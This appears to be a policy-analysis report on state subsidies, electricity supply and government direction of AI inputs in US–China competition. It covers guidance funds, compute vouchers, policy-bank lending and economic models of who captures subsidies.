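# State Subsidies, Electricity Pricing and Government Control of AI Inputs in US–China Competition

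## The inputs to AI and the claims made about state support

Governments in China and the United States pay part of the cost of chips, buildings and research for their artificial intelligence (AI) industries, shape the price and supply of electricity, and decide which products AI firms may buy, sell or build. China's government does more of this directly and through more layers of administration. In the United States, private investors pay most of the cost, and the government's strongest powers are in trade and national security. Business leaders and analysts in both countries claim that these differences will help decide which country leads in AI. Their claims conflict, and many of these people would gain from the policies they recommend.

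### What a frontier developer needs

A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Building one takes chips, electricity, data centers, capital, skilled people and data. Published lists of these inputs differ slightly. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper from the maker of ChatGPT, names chips, data, energy and talent. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names only chips, data and electricity. Neither list includes capital, though the money has to come first. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

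An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The resulting computing power is called compute.

Developers first use compute to train a model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Post-training then refines it, for instance by improving its reasoning. Answering users takes more compute, and this stage, called inference, also affects capability. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents solve harder tasks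 when evaluators let them use more compute. Better algorithms and data, which come from skilled people, also drive progress.

The physical inputs combine by multiplication. The calculations a data center performs equal the number of running chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the software achieves, times the hours. Electricity caps the number of running chips:

running chips ≤ site power ÷ (power per chip × PUE)

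Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power use divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so it reflects the overhead for cooling. If, for illustration, each chip and its share of the server draw 1.5 kilowatts and the PUE is 1.2, one gigawatt can power about 555,000 chips. A firm with one gigawatt and 800,000 chips must leave about 245,000 of them unused, and another shipment of chips would add no compute. A firm with the same gigawatt but 200,000 chips draws only 360 megawatts. Cheaper electricity would lower that firm's bill, but a second gigawatt would not increase its compute.

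The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output in this way. CSIS argues that in the United States it is electricity, because developers rank speed of connection above price. When the grid in Memphis could not supply Elon Musk's company xAI soon enough, xAI rented portable gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. China is short of chips, according to a note by the Chinese investment bank CICC described in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026).

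Electricity is measured in two ways that speakers often confuse. Capacity is the power a plant or site can deliver at one moment, in gigawatts (GW), while energy is what customers use over time, in kilowatt-hours. A 1 GW plant running continuously for a year produces 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, but a solar farm with the same rating produces a fraction of that. Grid planners therefore count only part of a plant's rated capacity. CSIS uses the percentages of PJM, the largest American grid operator, which counts 95 percent of a nuclear plant's rating toward peak demand, 78 percent of a gas plant's, 34 percent of an onshore wind farm's and 13 percent of a solar farm's.

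### Forms of state support

A subsidy is a transfer, tax break, cheap loan or price discount that lowers a firm's costs at public expense. Grants appear as spending in a budget, but tax breaks usually do not, because the government is collecting less revenue rather than spending more. State equity, in which a government buys shares in a firm, is a subsidy only to the extent that the government accepts worse terms than a private investor would. It can also give the government votes or a board seat. Much Chinese state investment goes through government guidance funds, which invest public capital in priority industries, often through private managers. Chinese cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for rented compute.

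State direction, by contrast, is government action that decides what AI firms may buy, sell, build or own. But governments often attach conditions to money, so the same measure both funds a firm and directs it.

### How the two systems work

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay from summer 2026, describes how China's central government sets goals and lower levels of government compete to meet them. Five-year plans and programs such as AI Plus, a 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, signal the center's priorities. Provincial and city officials win promotion by showing results during their terms, so they compete for AI firms by offering vouchers, local funds and free office space. Provinces that want money from national funds usually have to put in their own. Beijing plans some infrastructure directly, as with its Eastern Data, Western Computing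 program, which moves computing work from the coast to western provinces with cheap power and land. State-owned companies run the grid. In Quartz's *Experts warn U.S. grid limits could hand AI advantage to China*, the energy analyst David Fishman credits state planning with building ahead of demand, even when a project loses money at first. Yet the firms that train the best-known models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are largely private. The competition between provinces also produces duplication. Xi Jinping complained about this in July 2025, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

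In the United States, private capital leads, with technology companies and their investors choosing what to build and where. Federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024 totaled less than a tenth of private AI investment in 2025 alone, based on figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). State commissions regulate utilities, regional organizations run much of the transmission grid, and a federal commission oversees interstate power markets, so no single authority can coordinate a data center with a power plant and the transmission line between them. States compete for data centers with tax exemptions, but no national plan sets their goals. Federal agencies have more power in trade and security, where they restrict exports of advanced chips to China, set tariffs, and can use the Defense Production Act to require manufacturers to fill chosen orders first. *American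 Affairs* describes the two systems as near-opposites, with Chinese authorities regulating algorithms closely and helping to build hardware, while American authorities have mostly left software alone and slowed construction with permits and overlapping jurisdictions.

### The "electron gap"

The best-known claim about state support is that China's plentiful, cheap electricity will make up for its weaker chips. The idea's slogan, the "electron gap", came from OpenAI. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office on October 27, 2025 that this gap threatened the American lead. China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States 51 GW. Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year.

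OpenAI was planning 10 GW of its own data centers at the time, so it had a good deal to gain. The letter also asks the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to offer grants, loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers in the supply chain. *Electrons Are Destiny*, published a month earlier, contrasts free markets with China's command economy, then proposes federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

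The gap is real, but the headline ratio of more than eight to one overstates it, because it compares rated capacity and much of what China added was solar and wind. Measured as energy, China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). OpenAI's papers are also imprecise with percentages. The September paper puts the American share of global growth at 12 percent, which cannot be right for capacity. The two countries' additions alone total 480 GW, and the American 51 GW is under 11 percent of that. The 12 percent figure is 51 GW as a share of China's 429 GW. New Chinese capacity also serves steel mills and apartment blocks as well as data centers, so neither ratio measures how much power is available for AI.

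Elon Musk makes a similar case. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called electrical power the limiting factor for AI deployment and predicted that the industry would soon make "more chips than we can turn on". In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, from July, he said there was a "good chance" that Chinese firms would become the leaders at some point, citing the country's electricity supply and its ability to build robots. His forecast depends on China overcoming a shortage of advanced chips, which he accepts is holding it back now. He expects Chinese firms to do this by building their own lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon. Musk has a commercial interest in the argument. He controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and wants to put data centers in orbit, and a power shortage on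 the ground is part of the case for doing so.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the strongest claim. "China is going to win the AI race," he told the *Financial Times* in November 2025, pointing to Chinese energy subsidies and the prospect of new AI rules in American states. Later the same day, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025), he issued a softer statement that China was "nanoseconds behind" and America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". By then Nvidia had lost the Chinese market, which Huang valued at $50 billion. The United States had barred Nvidia's best chips from China, and China had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, which left the company with a Chinese market share of roughly zero, as Tom's Hardware's *China is going to win the AI race* notes. The subsidies Huang complained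 of also favored his competitors, since they went only to data centers that used Chinese chips. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, a position on national strategy that also matches Nvidia's commercial interest (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Chinese writers also make this claim. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, a report for the state-run *Global Times*, calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave" (the one that limits how much water a barrel can hold), a message that suits a government under foreign chip restrictions. The economist Andy Xie (2026) proposes a different mechanism in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*. He argues that if AI models become interchangeable commodities, customers will choose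 by price, and the cost of electricity will drive the price. His argument is about competition to sell the use of models, which a country could win without training the best one.

These versions mix up two benefits of Chinese electricity, its low price and its ready availability. Both help a developer who has chips, and power can compensate for chips that use more energy per calculation if the developer can get enough of them, but it cannot replace missing chips. In Guizhou, a mountainous southwestern province with more than fifty data centers, cheap hydropower has plainly not been enough to provide as much AI compute as one large American site. American Affairs puts the province's projected AI compute for 2026 at the equivalent of about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what xAI has at one site in Memphis. The conversion is rough because it assumes low-precision arithmetic.

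### Private capital and state money

Other analysts focus on funding. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that private investors committed 23 times as much to AI in the United States as in China. The report adds that this comparison likely understates China's total because it omits guidance funds. Recorded Future, a security-intelligence company, judged in 2025 that Chinese public funding for AI probably exceeded American public funding, while American private investment was far larger than Chinese. Analysts dispute whether state money closes the gap. Zhao's *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (2026) argues that it does so only in part, since guidance funds have historically paid out about half of what they committed.

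The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* gives one reason private investors have not followed the state. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can sell the output of a new data center to customers worldwide, whereas Chinese cloud companies sell mostly at home, where a price war has made it hard to charge for models.

The same gap has been used to argue for opposite policies. Caixin Global's commentary *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) argues that private investors spend too little on AI because much of its benefit goes to firms and people who never pay the developer. It says an overexcited stock market happens to correct this shortfall in the United States, while China has no such market and should use state-backed finance instead, even if some projects are redundant. The commentary also calls for looser fiscal and monetary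 policy in Beijing. CICC, whose note found a similar gap in venture capital, earns fees from raising money for Chinese companies.

### State direction as help or hindrance

The argument that state direction speeds up an industry rests mostly on examples from infrastructure. Fishman contrasts Chinese planners with American private investors, who typically want their money back within five years, although a grid project can take ten. OpenAI concedes that command systems can build fast but insists that democracies innovate better. The American Affairs essay argues that the United States has no equivalent to China's coordination, and it openly advocates that Washington compete harder.

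Recorded Future disagrees, judging that Chinese regulation probably hampers the country's AI capabilities and lengthens development. It sells assessments of foreign threats, so it seems to have little reason to understate China's capabilities. Even the American Affairs essay acknowledges that standards can require months of paperwork from small developers. Both views may be correct because they concern different inputs, and a state can speed up substation construction while slowing software development.

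### Pace and direction

People who speak of "winning" usually merge two questions. One is the pace of frontier development, or how quickly a country's best models reach new levels of general capability, and the other is its direction, or what developers aim for. Developers may pursue general capability or useful applications, train on domestic or foreign chips, and keep a model closed or release it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out that openness has degrees, since a developer may publish the weights but restrict the license or withhold the documentation.

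Zhao estimated in February 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months, but reported that 67 percent of Chinese industrial firms had put AI into production, compared with 34 percent of comparable American firms. Such adoption figures depend heavily on what counts as deployment, but they fit the stated aims of the AI Plus plan, which sets adoption targets and does not mention a race with America. Chinese aims vary, though. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence, a system that outperforms human experts in nearly every field, while the central government appears not to have committed to one path yet, according to American Affairs.

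Several Chinese subsidies are designed to influence the direction of AI development. The city of Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a developer that makes a model open source, and 5 million yuan for products with applications in manufacturing and heavy industry. Beijing's vouchers refund 40 percent of the cost of compute on Chinese-made chips and 30 percent on foreign ones. The electricity subsidies that angered Huang cut bills by up to half, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Gizmodo's *Nvidia CEO Says China Will Win the Global AI Race*. A developer that switches to slower domestic chips to get such a discount may train its next model later as a result. The subsidy would then change the direction of Chinese AI and slow its progress, at least until the extra orders helped Chinese chipmakers improve.

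A difference in direction does not prove that policy caused it. Zhao attributes the Chinese focus on efficient models and quick deployment to scarce capital and to customers who expect AI to be free. American Affairs also cites restricted access to chips and the influence of local governments. A developer short of chips and money might well have made the same choices without vouchers.

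## What economic theory says a subsidy does

A subsidy can speed up frontier AI only if it leads to investment that would not have happened without public support, which economists call additionality. A voucher that leaves a developer's choices unchanged only makes the developer richer. Three other conditions matter as much. The subsidy has to lower the cost of the input that limits development, and suppliers have to be able to provide more of that input when buyers offer more money. The benefit also has to reach firms that train frontier models, when it could easily stop with their suppliers or go to firms that use compute for something else.

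If any of these conditions fails completely, a subsidy has close to zero effect on the pace of frontier development, however large the budget. Identifying which input currently limits development requires evidence that theory cannot supply, such as how many delivered chips are idle for lack of power. The limiting input may differ between two developers in the same city.

### Who ends up with the money

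The share of a subsidy that each party keeps is its incidence, and it depends on how supply and demand respond to price. Suppose that developers' demand for chips follows

P = 10 − 0.05Q

where Q is the number of units and P is the price of each. If exactly 100 units exist, the price is 5. The government now gives buyers a voucher worth 2 per unit. Every buyer will pay 2 more than before, there are still only 100 units to compete for, and the price rises to 7.

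If suppliers can expand output at rising cost, along the line P = 2 + 0.03Q, the market without a voucher again settles at 100 units and a price of 5. With a voucher, the quantity solves 12 − 0.05Q = 2 + 0.03Q, which gives 125 units.

| | No voucher | Voucher, fixed supply | Voucher, supply that can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Price sellers receive | 5 | 7 | 5.75 |
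| Price buyers pay, net of voucher | 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Cost to the government | 0 | 200 | 250 |

With fixed supply, sellers keep all 200 of the subsidy and the amount of computing doesn't rise. The result would be the same if the government paid sellers directly. When supply can grow, buyers keep 1.25 of every 2 the government spends, but the subsidy still increases computing only modestly. Developers would have bought 100 of the 125 units anyway, so the government pays 10 for each extra unit, although sellers receive only 5.75 per unit. Buyers' own spending falls from 500 to about 469, so some public money has replaced private money.

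The supply of chips in China is close to fixed. American controls cover both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, including the lithography systems of the Dutch company ASML, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A higher Chinese price therefore cannot quickly bring more chips from foreign or domestic factories. The legal quantity also depends on officials as well as on price, because exports require licenses. In January 2026 the United States moved exports of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Supply is probably not completely fixed, though. The controls do not themselves provide a way to detect chips diverted through third countries or equivalent compute rented abroad, and a voucher that raised Chinese prices would make diverting chips and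 renting out compute more profitable.

Electricity in a region with surplus power would behave more like the case where supply can grow. While plants stand partly idle, a new data center can draw more power without raising the price much, so it keeps most of a discount. It uses the extra power only if it has chips to run. Where the grid is full, electricity behaves like the fixed supply of chips, and a discount raises the value of sites that already have a connection or lengthens the queue for new connections.

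A voucher can still change who gets a fixed supply. If the buyers in the example are split into two equal groups, frontier developers and everyone else, and only the frontier developers get the voucher, the price rises to 6. The frontier developers pay 4 after the voucher and take 60 units instead of 50, while the others drop from 50 to 40. Frontier training speeds up, but less is left for other uses. If the government gives the voucher to application startups instead, it slows frontier training by the same amount.

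How much of a subsidy sellers keep depends on the elasticities of supply and demand, which are the percentage changes in quantity that follow a 1 percent change in price. For a small subsidy, the sellers' share is the elasticity of demand divided by the sum of the two elasticities. *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee, 1997) estimated a short-run supply elasticity of about 1 for American capital equipment and found that a 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent. The effect lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports, both of which currently apply to AI chips in China.

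Other economists dispute the estimate. *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) reports that the link between tax incentives and prices disappears after controlling for equipment makers' input costs. Edgerton (2011), in *Estimating Machinery Supply Elasticities Using Output Price Booms*, studied surges in demand for construction, farm and mining machinery and estimated a supply elasticity of about 5, which would leave sellers with only about 17 percent of a tax incentive. During the housing boom, construction machinery sales rose 44 percent above trend and prices about 5 percent. Edgerton attributes much of this flexibility to imports, which export controls are designed to cut off. He also cites a study of the Toyota Prius, whose price did not rise in response to tax incentives even though its supply was quite inelastic. A seller may hold its price and let customers wait.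 The buyers at the front of the queue then get the subsidy, but no extra units are produced.

Theory provides the formula for these shares but not the elasticities, so it cannot establish the size of any effect. The two estimates, 1 and 5, would justify quite different policies, and neither comes from data on AI chips.

The supply of skilled workers also grows slowly. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee found that American research spending went partly into higher wages, and that ignoring this could make such policies look 30 to 50 percent more effective than they were. Firms without federal support had to pay the higher wages too, which crowded out some private research. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001), Romer argued that the government should have asked whether universities could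 train more scientists before it subsidized firms to hire them.

### Models of subsidized compute and power

The voucher example has many sellers and a uniform product, but AI markets have a few powerful developers, who can respond to a subsidy by changing their prices or their models.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider of a general-purpose model and two rival firms that pay to fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning on V units of data raises a product's quality by V. It costs the provider c_F × V² in compute and the firm c_V × V² in data preparation. When the government pays part of the compute bill, the provider charges less for fine-tuning, the firms do more of it, and consumers always gain. But the gain exceeds the public cost only if c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold and the subsidy rate is not too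 high. Where data preparation is expensive, cheaper compute leads to little extra fine-tuning, another case of the binding-constraint problem.

In the limiting case where the two firms' products do not compete, the threshold is 1. For example, if c_F is 0.2 and c_V is 0.3, the sum is 0.8. The best subsidy rate is then one third of the compute bill, and a subsidy above about 55 percent costs more than consumers gain. This test is strict because it counts the whole public cost against consumers' gains and leaves out profits. With profits included, a small subsidy in this limiting case would be worthwhile at any cost the model allows, because a provider with market power sells too little fine-tuning without a subsidy.

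These results all assume that the general-purpose model's quality is fixed, so they concern applications, not frontier training. They could support a subsidy under China's AI Plus plan, which aims to increase AI adoption.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a subsidy for using models can backfire. In the paper, an established developer expects a competitor to arrive later. It chooses a high or a low license fee and decides how open to make its model. The firm that builds an application on the model gets better at adapting it through use, which makes it harder to switch to the competitor. When this experience matters a great deal, the developer charges the low fee at first to keep its customer. A subsidy increases current use, which makes the high fee more attractive. In the paper's numerical illustration, the fees are 0.8 and 2.5 and the subsidy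 is 0.5 per use. If the developer switches to the high fee, the customer's net price rises from 0.8 to 2.0, and the developer also makes the model less open. Customers, users and society as a whole are then worse off, even before counting the public cost of the subsidy.

When experience matters less, the same subsidy can lead the developer to open its model fully and let the customer leave for the competitor later. Both developers, the customer and users gain, but their combined gain may not exceed what the government spends. The fee rises by more than the subsidy partly because the economic model allows only two fees, and a developer that could raise its fee gradually might respond less sharply. Openness could still change, however, and a government that monitored only prices would miss it. Xu and colleagues also point to housing vouchers, where a general increase in their value raised rents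 but barely improved the homes, and to subsidized fertilizer in Malawi, which partly replaced fertilizer that farmers would have bought anyway.

In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) compare how fast an AI model's market value and energy use grow as its capability increases. If value grows at least as fast as energy use, which they think may be true near today's frontier, the developer pushes toward the highest available capability even on fossil power, and cheaper electricity would mostly add to its profit. If energy use grows faster, power costs limit capability and cheaper electricity raises it. Their analysis covers a single period, so it leaves out the months a developer may spend waiting for a grid connection.

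### When both sides subsidize

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race between developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to X^β, where X is the compute used for it, and each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The paper's main illustration sets β at 0.5. If a subsidy gives one of two equal developers 25 percent more compute, as in the voucher example, and neither changes how it divides its compute, the subsidized developer's performance rises by about 12 percent and its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 53 percent. If the other country matches the subsidy, both developers perform about 12 percent better and the odds are even again.

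Subsidies can make AI development less safe. Cheaper compute for two identical developers makes a disaster more likely if performance grows faster with compute than safety does. A very large subsidy to only one developer makes a disaster less likely, because that developer can win comfortably and spend the rest on safety, but a moderate subsidy may only make the race closer.

Governments might match each other's subsidies for commercial reasons alone. In *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, Hashimzade and Sun (2026) modeled two countries that each pay part of their own firm's research costs, while the importing country can also tax the foreign firm's sales. When the products are substitutes, a subsidy increases the home firm's research and reduces its rival's. It also gives the other government a reason to subsidize more, but the increase can be very small. In an example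 with the paper's illustrative research costs, moderately similar products and no network effects, when one government goes from paying none of its firm's research costs to paying a third, the other raises its own share from about 2.0 to 2.2 percent.

Whether a subsidy contest between two countries does harm depends largely on network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. If these effects are weak, the countries' combined welfare falls. If they are strong and the products differ enough, both countries can gain, because buyers ignore how their purchases benefit other users and would buy too little without subsidies. Leading American and Chinese models can be used for many of the same tasks, which puts them nearer to the case where one country's gain is the other's loss.

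In both models, extra money always buys more compute or more research. If the two sides instead competed for the same limited supply of chips, matching subsidies would raise the chipmaker's profits without speeding up either side.

### Arguments for and against support, and how to test them

Network effects are one kind of spillover, a benefit to people outside the transaction. Spillovers are the standard reason to subsidize research. In the voucher example, when supply can grow, the voucher costs 250 and buyers and sellers together gain 225, so 25 is lost. The policy is still worthwhile if each of the 25 extra units brings outsiders a benefit worth more than 1. With fixed supply, there are no extra units and so no extra spillovers, however valuable AI research may be.

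Spillovers can be measured by how a subsidy affects firms that did not receive it. If subsidized research spreads, these firms should improve, perhaps by building on open-weight models that the recipients release. If the subsidy mainly bids up chip prices and engineers' wages, they should face higher costs and do less research. American firms can also use Chinese open-weight models, so a strong spillover may speed up AI development in both countries and leave the gap between them unchanged.

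Supporters also argue that states can coordinate investments that depend on each other. Nobody wants to build a power line to an empty field, or a data center without a power line. Critics answer that officials copy one another, funding whatever is fashionable or favored by the central government. Xi made this complaint about provinces that all chose AI. Either behavior would lead to a burst of construction, so the amount built doesn't show which one is happening. Coordination should produce power plants, lines and data centers that start up together and stay busy, while copying should produce many similar data centers with few customers.

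Misallocation, the use of money or labor where it produces less than it could elsewhere, can result from honest error or from capture, in which firms use political influence to obtain support. Officials who lack information should make mistakes that have little to do with firms' political connections, and should stop funding firms that fail. Under capture, connected firms would be more likely to get money than equally capable firms without connections, and failing recipients would keep getting it.

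The security argument for subsidies is that paying for slower domestic chips can insure a country against losing foreign ones. Some inefficiency is expected, so high costs in ordinary years do not refute the argument. The relevant evidence is how much compute developers can still obtain when foreign supply stops.

The strongest argument for subsidizing Chinese chips that are worse than rival chips today is learning by doing, in which producers become more efficient as they make more. The IMF's *Industrial Policy Can Lift Productivity—but Comes With Risks and Trade-offs* (2025) reports simulations in which support helps industries that learn this way, but warns that governments may struggle to identify them in advance. According to the IMF's technical annex (2025), the learning model covers only one sector, so it leaves out what the rest of the economy gives up. Grjebine (2025), discussing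 the same research, notes that poor targeting can lower overall productivity by moving labor and capital out of more efficient sectors.

Ending the subsidy is the natural test of whether suppliers have learned to produce at lower cost. If experience has lowered their costs by 1 per unit in the voucher example, sales settle at 112.5 units after the voucher ends, instead of the 100 they would fall back to without learning. Costs can fall for other reasons, so the test also needs a similar industry that got no support. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) criticizes much of the older research for relying on correlations that were hard to interpret. The World Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* cautions that gains from learning take time and that ending support too early can reduce them, but defenders of any failing program can use the same argument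 to extend it.

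## What budgets, funds and tax records show about public money

Public accounts show how much support each government gives, its legal form and often which firms receive it. They rarely show what those firms would have done without it, and several of the best-known totals include money that nobody has paid yet.

### China's investment funds

On paper, guidance funds are China's largest channel for public money. These funds buy shares, directly or through other funds, and expect to sell them later. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that they had 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital at the end of 2024. That figure, from the research firm Zero2IPO, is the total registered capital of 2,178 funds, which shareholders have promised but not necessarily paid in. It includes funds that build infrastructure in partnership with private companies.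 Without those, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan and targets of 10.39 trillion, so the targets exceeded the commitments by about 60 percent.

AI's share is much smaller. Nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Wang, and Zhao estimates that the funds have paid out about half of what they committed. Applying both shares to the 7.7 trillion gives a little under 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $130 billion, over more than two decades. This figure is crude because "AI-related" is a loose label and the calculation assumes that the funds paid out the same share of their commitments to AI firms as to other firms. But the largest American technology companies plan to spend about five times that amount in 2026 alone.

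China's National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, invests in the chip industry. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank supplied most of the capital. The first phase, in 2014, had 138.7 billion yuan and backed the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and equipment suppliers such as NAURA. A second phase of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019. The third phase, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan and prioritized AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The three phases total about 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion.

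The Big Fund is probably the Chinese program best aimed at the country's chip shortage, because it pays to expand the supply of chips rather than to help buyers purchase them, as a voucher would. Export controls on chipmaking equipment slow that expansion.

Two newer funds invest beyond chips. One is the 60 billion yuan National AI Industry Investment Fund for young firms, which the industry and finance ministries set up in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls. It covers areas from compute and data to applications, with an emphasis on robots and self-driving vehicles, so only part of its money could go to developers of frontier models. Some of its capital came from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding its 60 billion yuan to that phase's 344 billion counts some money twice.

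Less than a year later, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, and the finance ministry launched a 100 billion yuan national venture capital guidance fund. They want it to attract a trillion yuan of regional and private money over its lifetime. Its three regional funds have signed more than 25 deals in AI, chips, quantum technology and drug development.

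### How one yuan reaches a firm

When the national venture fund invests one yuan, the money goes first to a regional fund, such as the one for the Yangtze River Delta, which also takes money from other investors. The regional fund passes it to a smaller fund, typically run by a private venture capital manager, which raises more money and buys shares in a startup. The startup receives the one yuan of national money plus whatever the other investors added.

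By then, a total across all the levels would count the yuan four times, in the capital of the national fund, the regional fund and the smaller fund, and in the startup's funding round. The published sizes show some of this overlap. Wang puts the registered capital of the three regional funds at between 30 and 47 billion yuan each, or at least 107 billion in total, which is more than the national fund that seeded them.

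Each level also adds conditions. National funds nominally have 15 to 20 years to wait for a return, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. Many therefore impose a reinvestment requirement, which obliges a firm to bring capital back to the local economy in some form. If a city fund invests 50 million yuan and asks for 75 million yuan of local spending, a firm that already planned to build there loses nothing, but one with its engineers in another city has to open an office or a production line that it may not need. The public money then pays partly for the city's aims. Wang finds that companies often put off longer-term work to deliver such visible projects.

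Private managers are in a hurry too, because Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones and fewer of their companies can now list on a stock exchange. They protect themselves with a redemption clause, which requires a startup to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a deadline for listing or a target for revenue or valuation. If the investment were 100 million yuan and the simple interest were, say, 8 percent a year, a startup that missed its deadline after five years would owe 140 million yuan, probably when it could least afford to pay.

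More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a buyback clause, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Investors have begun to enforce these clauses aggressively. They also have reason to act quickly, because guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives them six months to use a buyback right once the startup has triggered it. An investment on these terms is closer to a loan than to the "patient capital" that Beijing has called for. It is also poorly suited to research that may take years and fail, including much frontier AI research.

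These incentives push money into the same sectors. When Beijing names a priority, provinces rewrite their funds' mandates, private managers follow, and founders move to where the money is. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023. Later that year, the industry ministry designated humanoid robots a potentially disruptive technology, and provinces and cities set up funds for them. Within two years, more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese startups in robotics and related fields raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 rounds, nearly as much as the national AI fund. One of the manufacturers, Unitree, was little known before the ministry's guidelines. It soon raised almost 1 billion yuan from state and private investors and is now seeking a stock-market valuation of 42 billion yuan.

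Wang, who interviewed investors and startup employees in China, concludes that this system wastes capital on individual companies but builds industries quickly. The robot case supports the part about state signals fairly well, because the money followed the guidelines. The language-model case is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had just set off a worldwide rush and many of those 130 models would surely have appeared without any signal from Beijing. Wang does not compare the favored sectors with similar ones that the state ignored, so the claim that public money moved them forward remains a judgment. Wang also thinks that the supply of funding does not limit Chinese AI companies. If that is right, another state fund would mainly add companies and would not speed up the arrival of the best Chinese models.

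### Vouchers and state banks

Compute vouchers are the simplest Chinese subsidy to classify because the city receives no shares and expects no repayment. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025, and Shenzhen has offered up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year. These modest sums could matter a great deal to a startup but hardly at all to a company such as Alibaba.

State banks move far more money. China has three policy banks, which lend for government purposes, and since 2025 they have run a program called "new policy-based financial instruments." The Xinhua article *2026年8000亿元新型政策性金融工具完成投放* (张 and 刘, 2026) reports that the banks placed 500 billion yuan through the program in 2025 and another 800 billion by October 28, 2026. All of the 2026 money went into project capital, the owner's share a project must have before commercial banks will lend to it. The central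 bank helps fund the policy banks with low-cost loans.

The AI portion of the 800 billion cannot be separated from the rest. China Development Bank reported 179 billion yuan for a group of fields that includes AI, the digital economy, green energy, medicine and consumption. The Agricultural Development Bank gave nearly 200 billion to a similar mix, and the Export-Import Bank put almost half of its 120 billion into emerging industries such as AI. Together these come to less than 440 billion yuan, which is an upper limit for AI's share, and the actual amount may be far lower.

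Individual projects show more clearly what the money buys. 杜 (2026) reports in *8000亿新型政策性金融工具已投放，三家银行支持方向差异化互补* that China Development Bank put 780 million yuan into three computing sites in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The Export-Import Bank put 9 billion yuan into a chip production base in Guangdong.

Officials and journalists often say that the 800 billion yuan "leveraged" more than 11.5 trillion yuan of investment, but that figure is the full cost of every project that received any of the money. The analyst Zhang Lin warned, in 中国证券报's *规模大 覆盖广 新型政策性金融工具投放提速* (2026), that investment over a project's whole life is not the same as construction within the year. The figure also includes some projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

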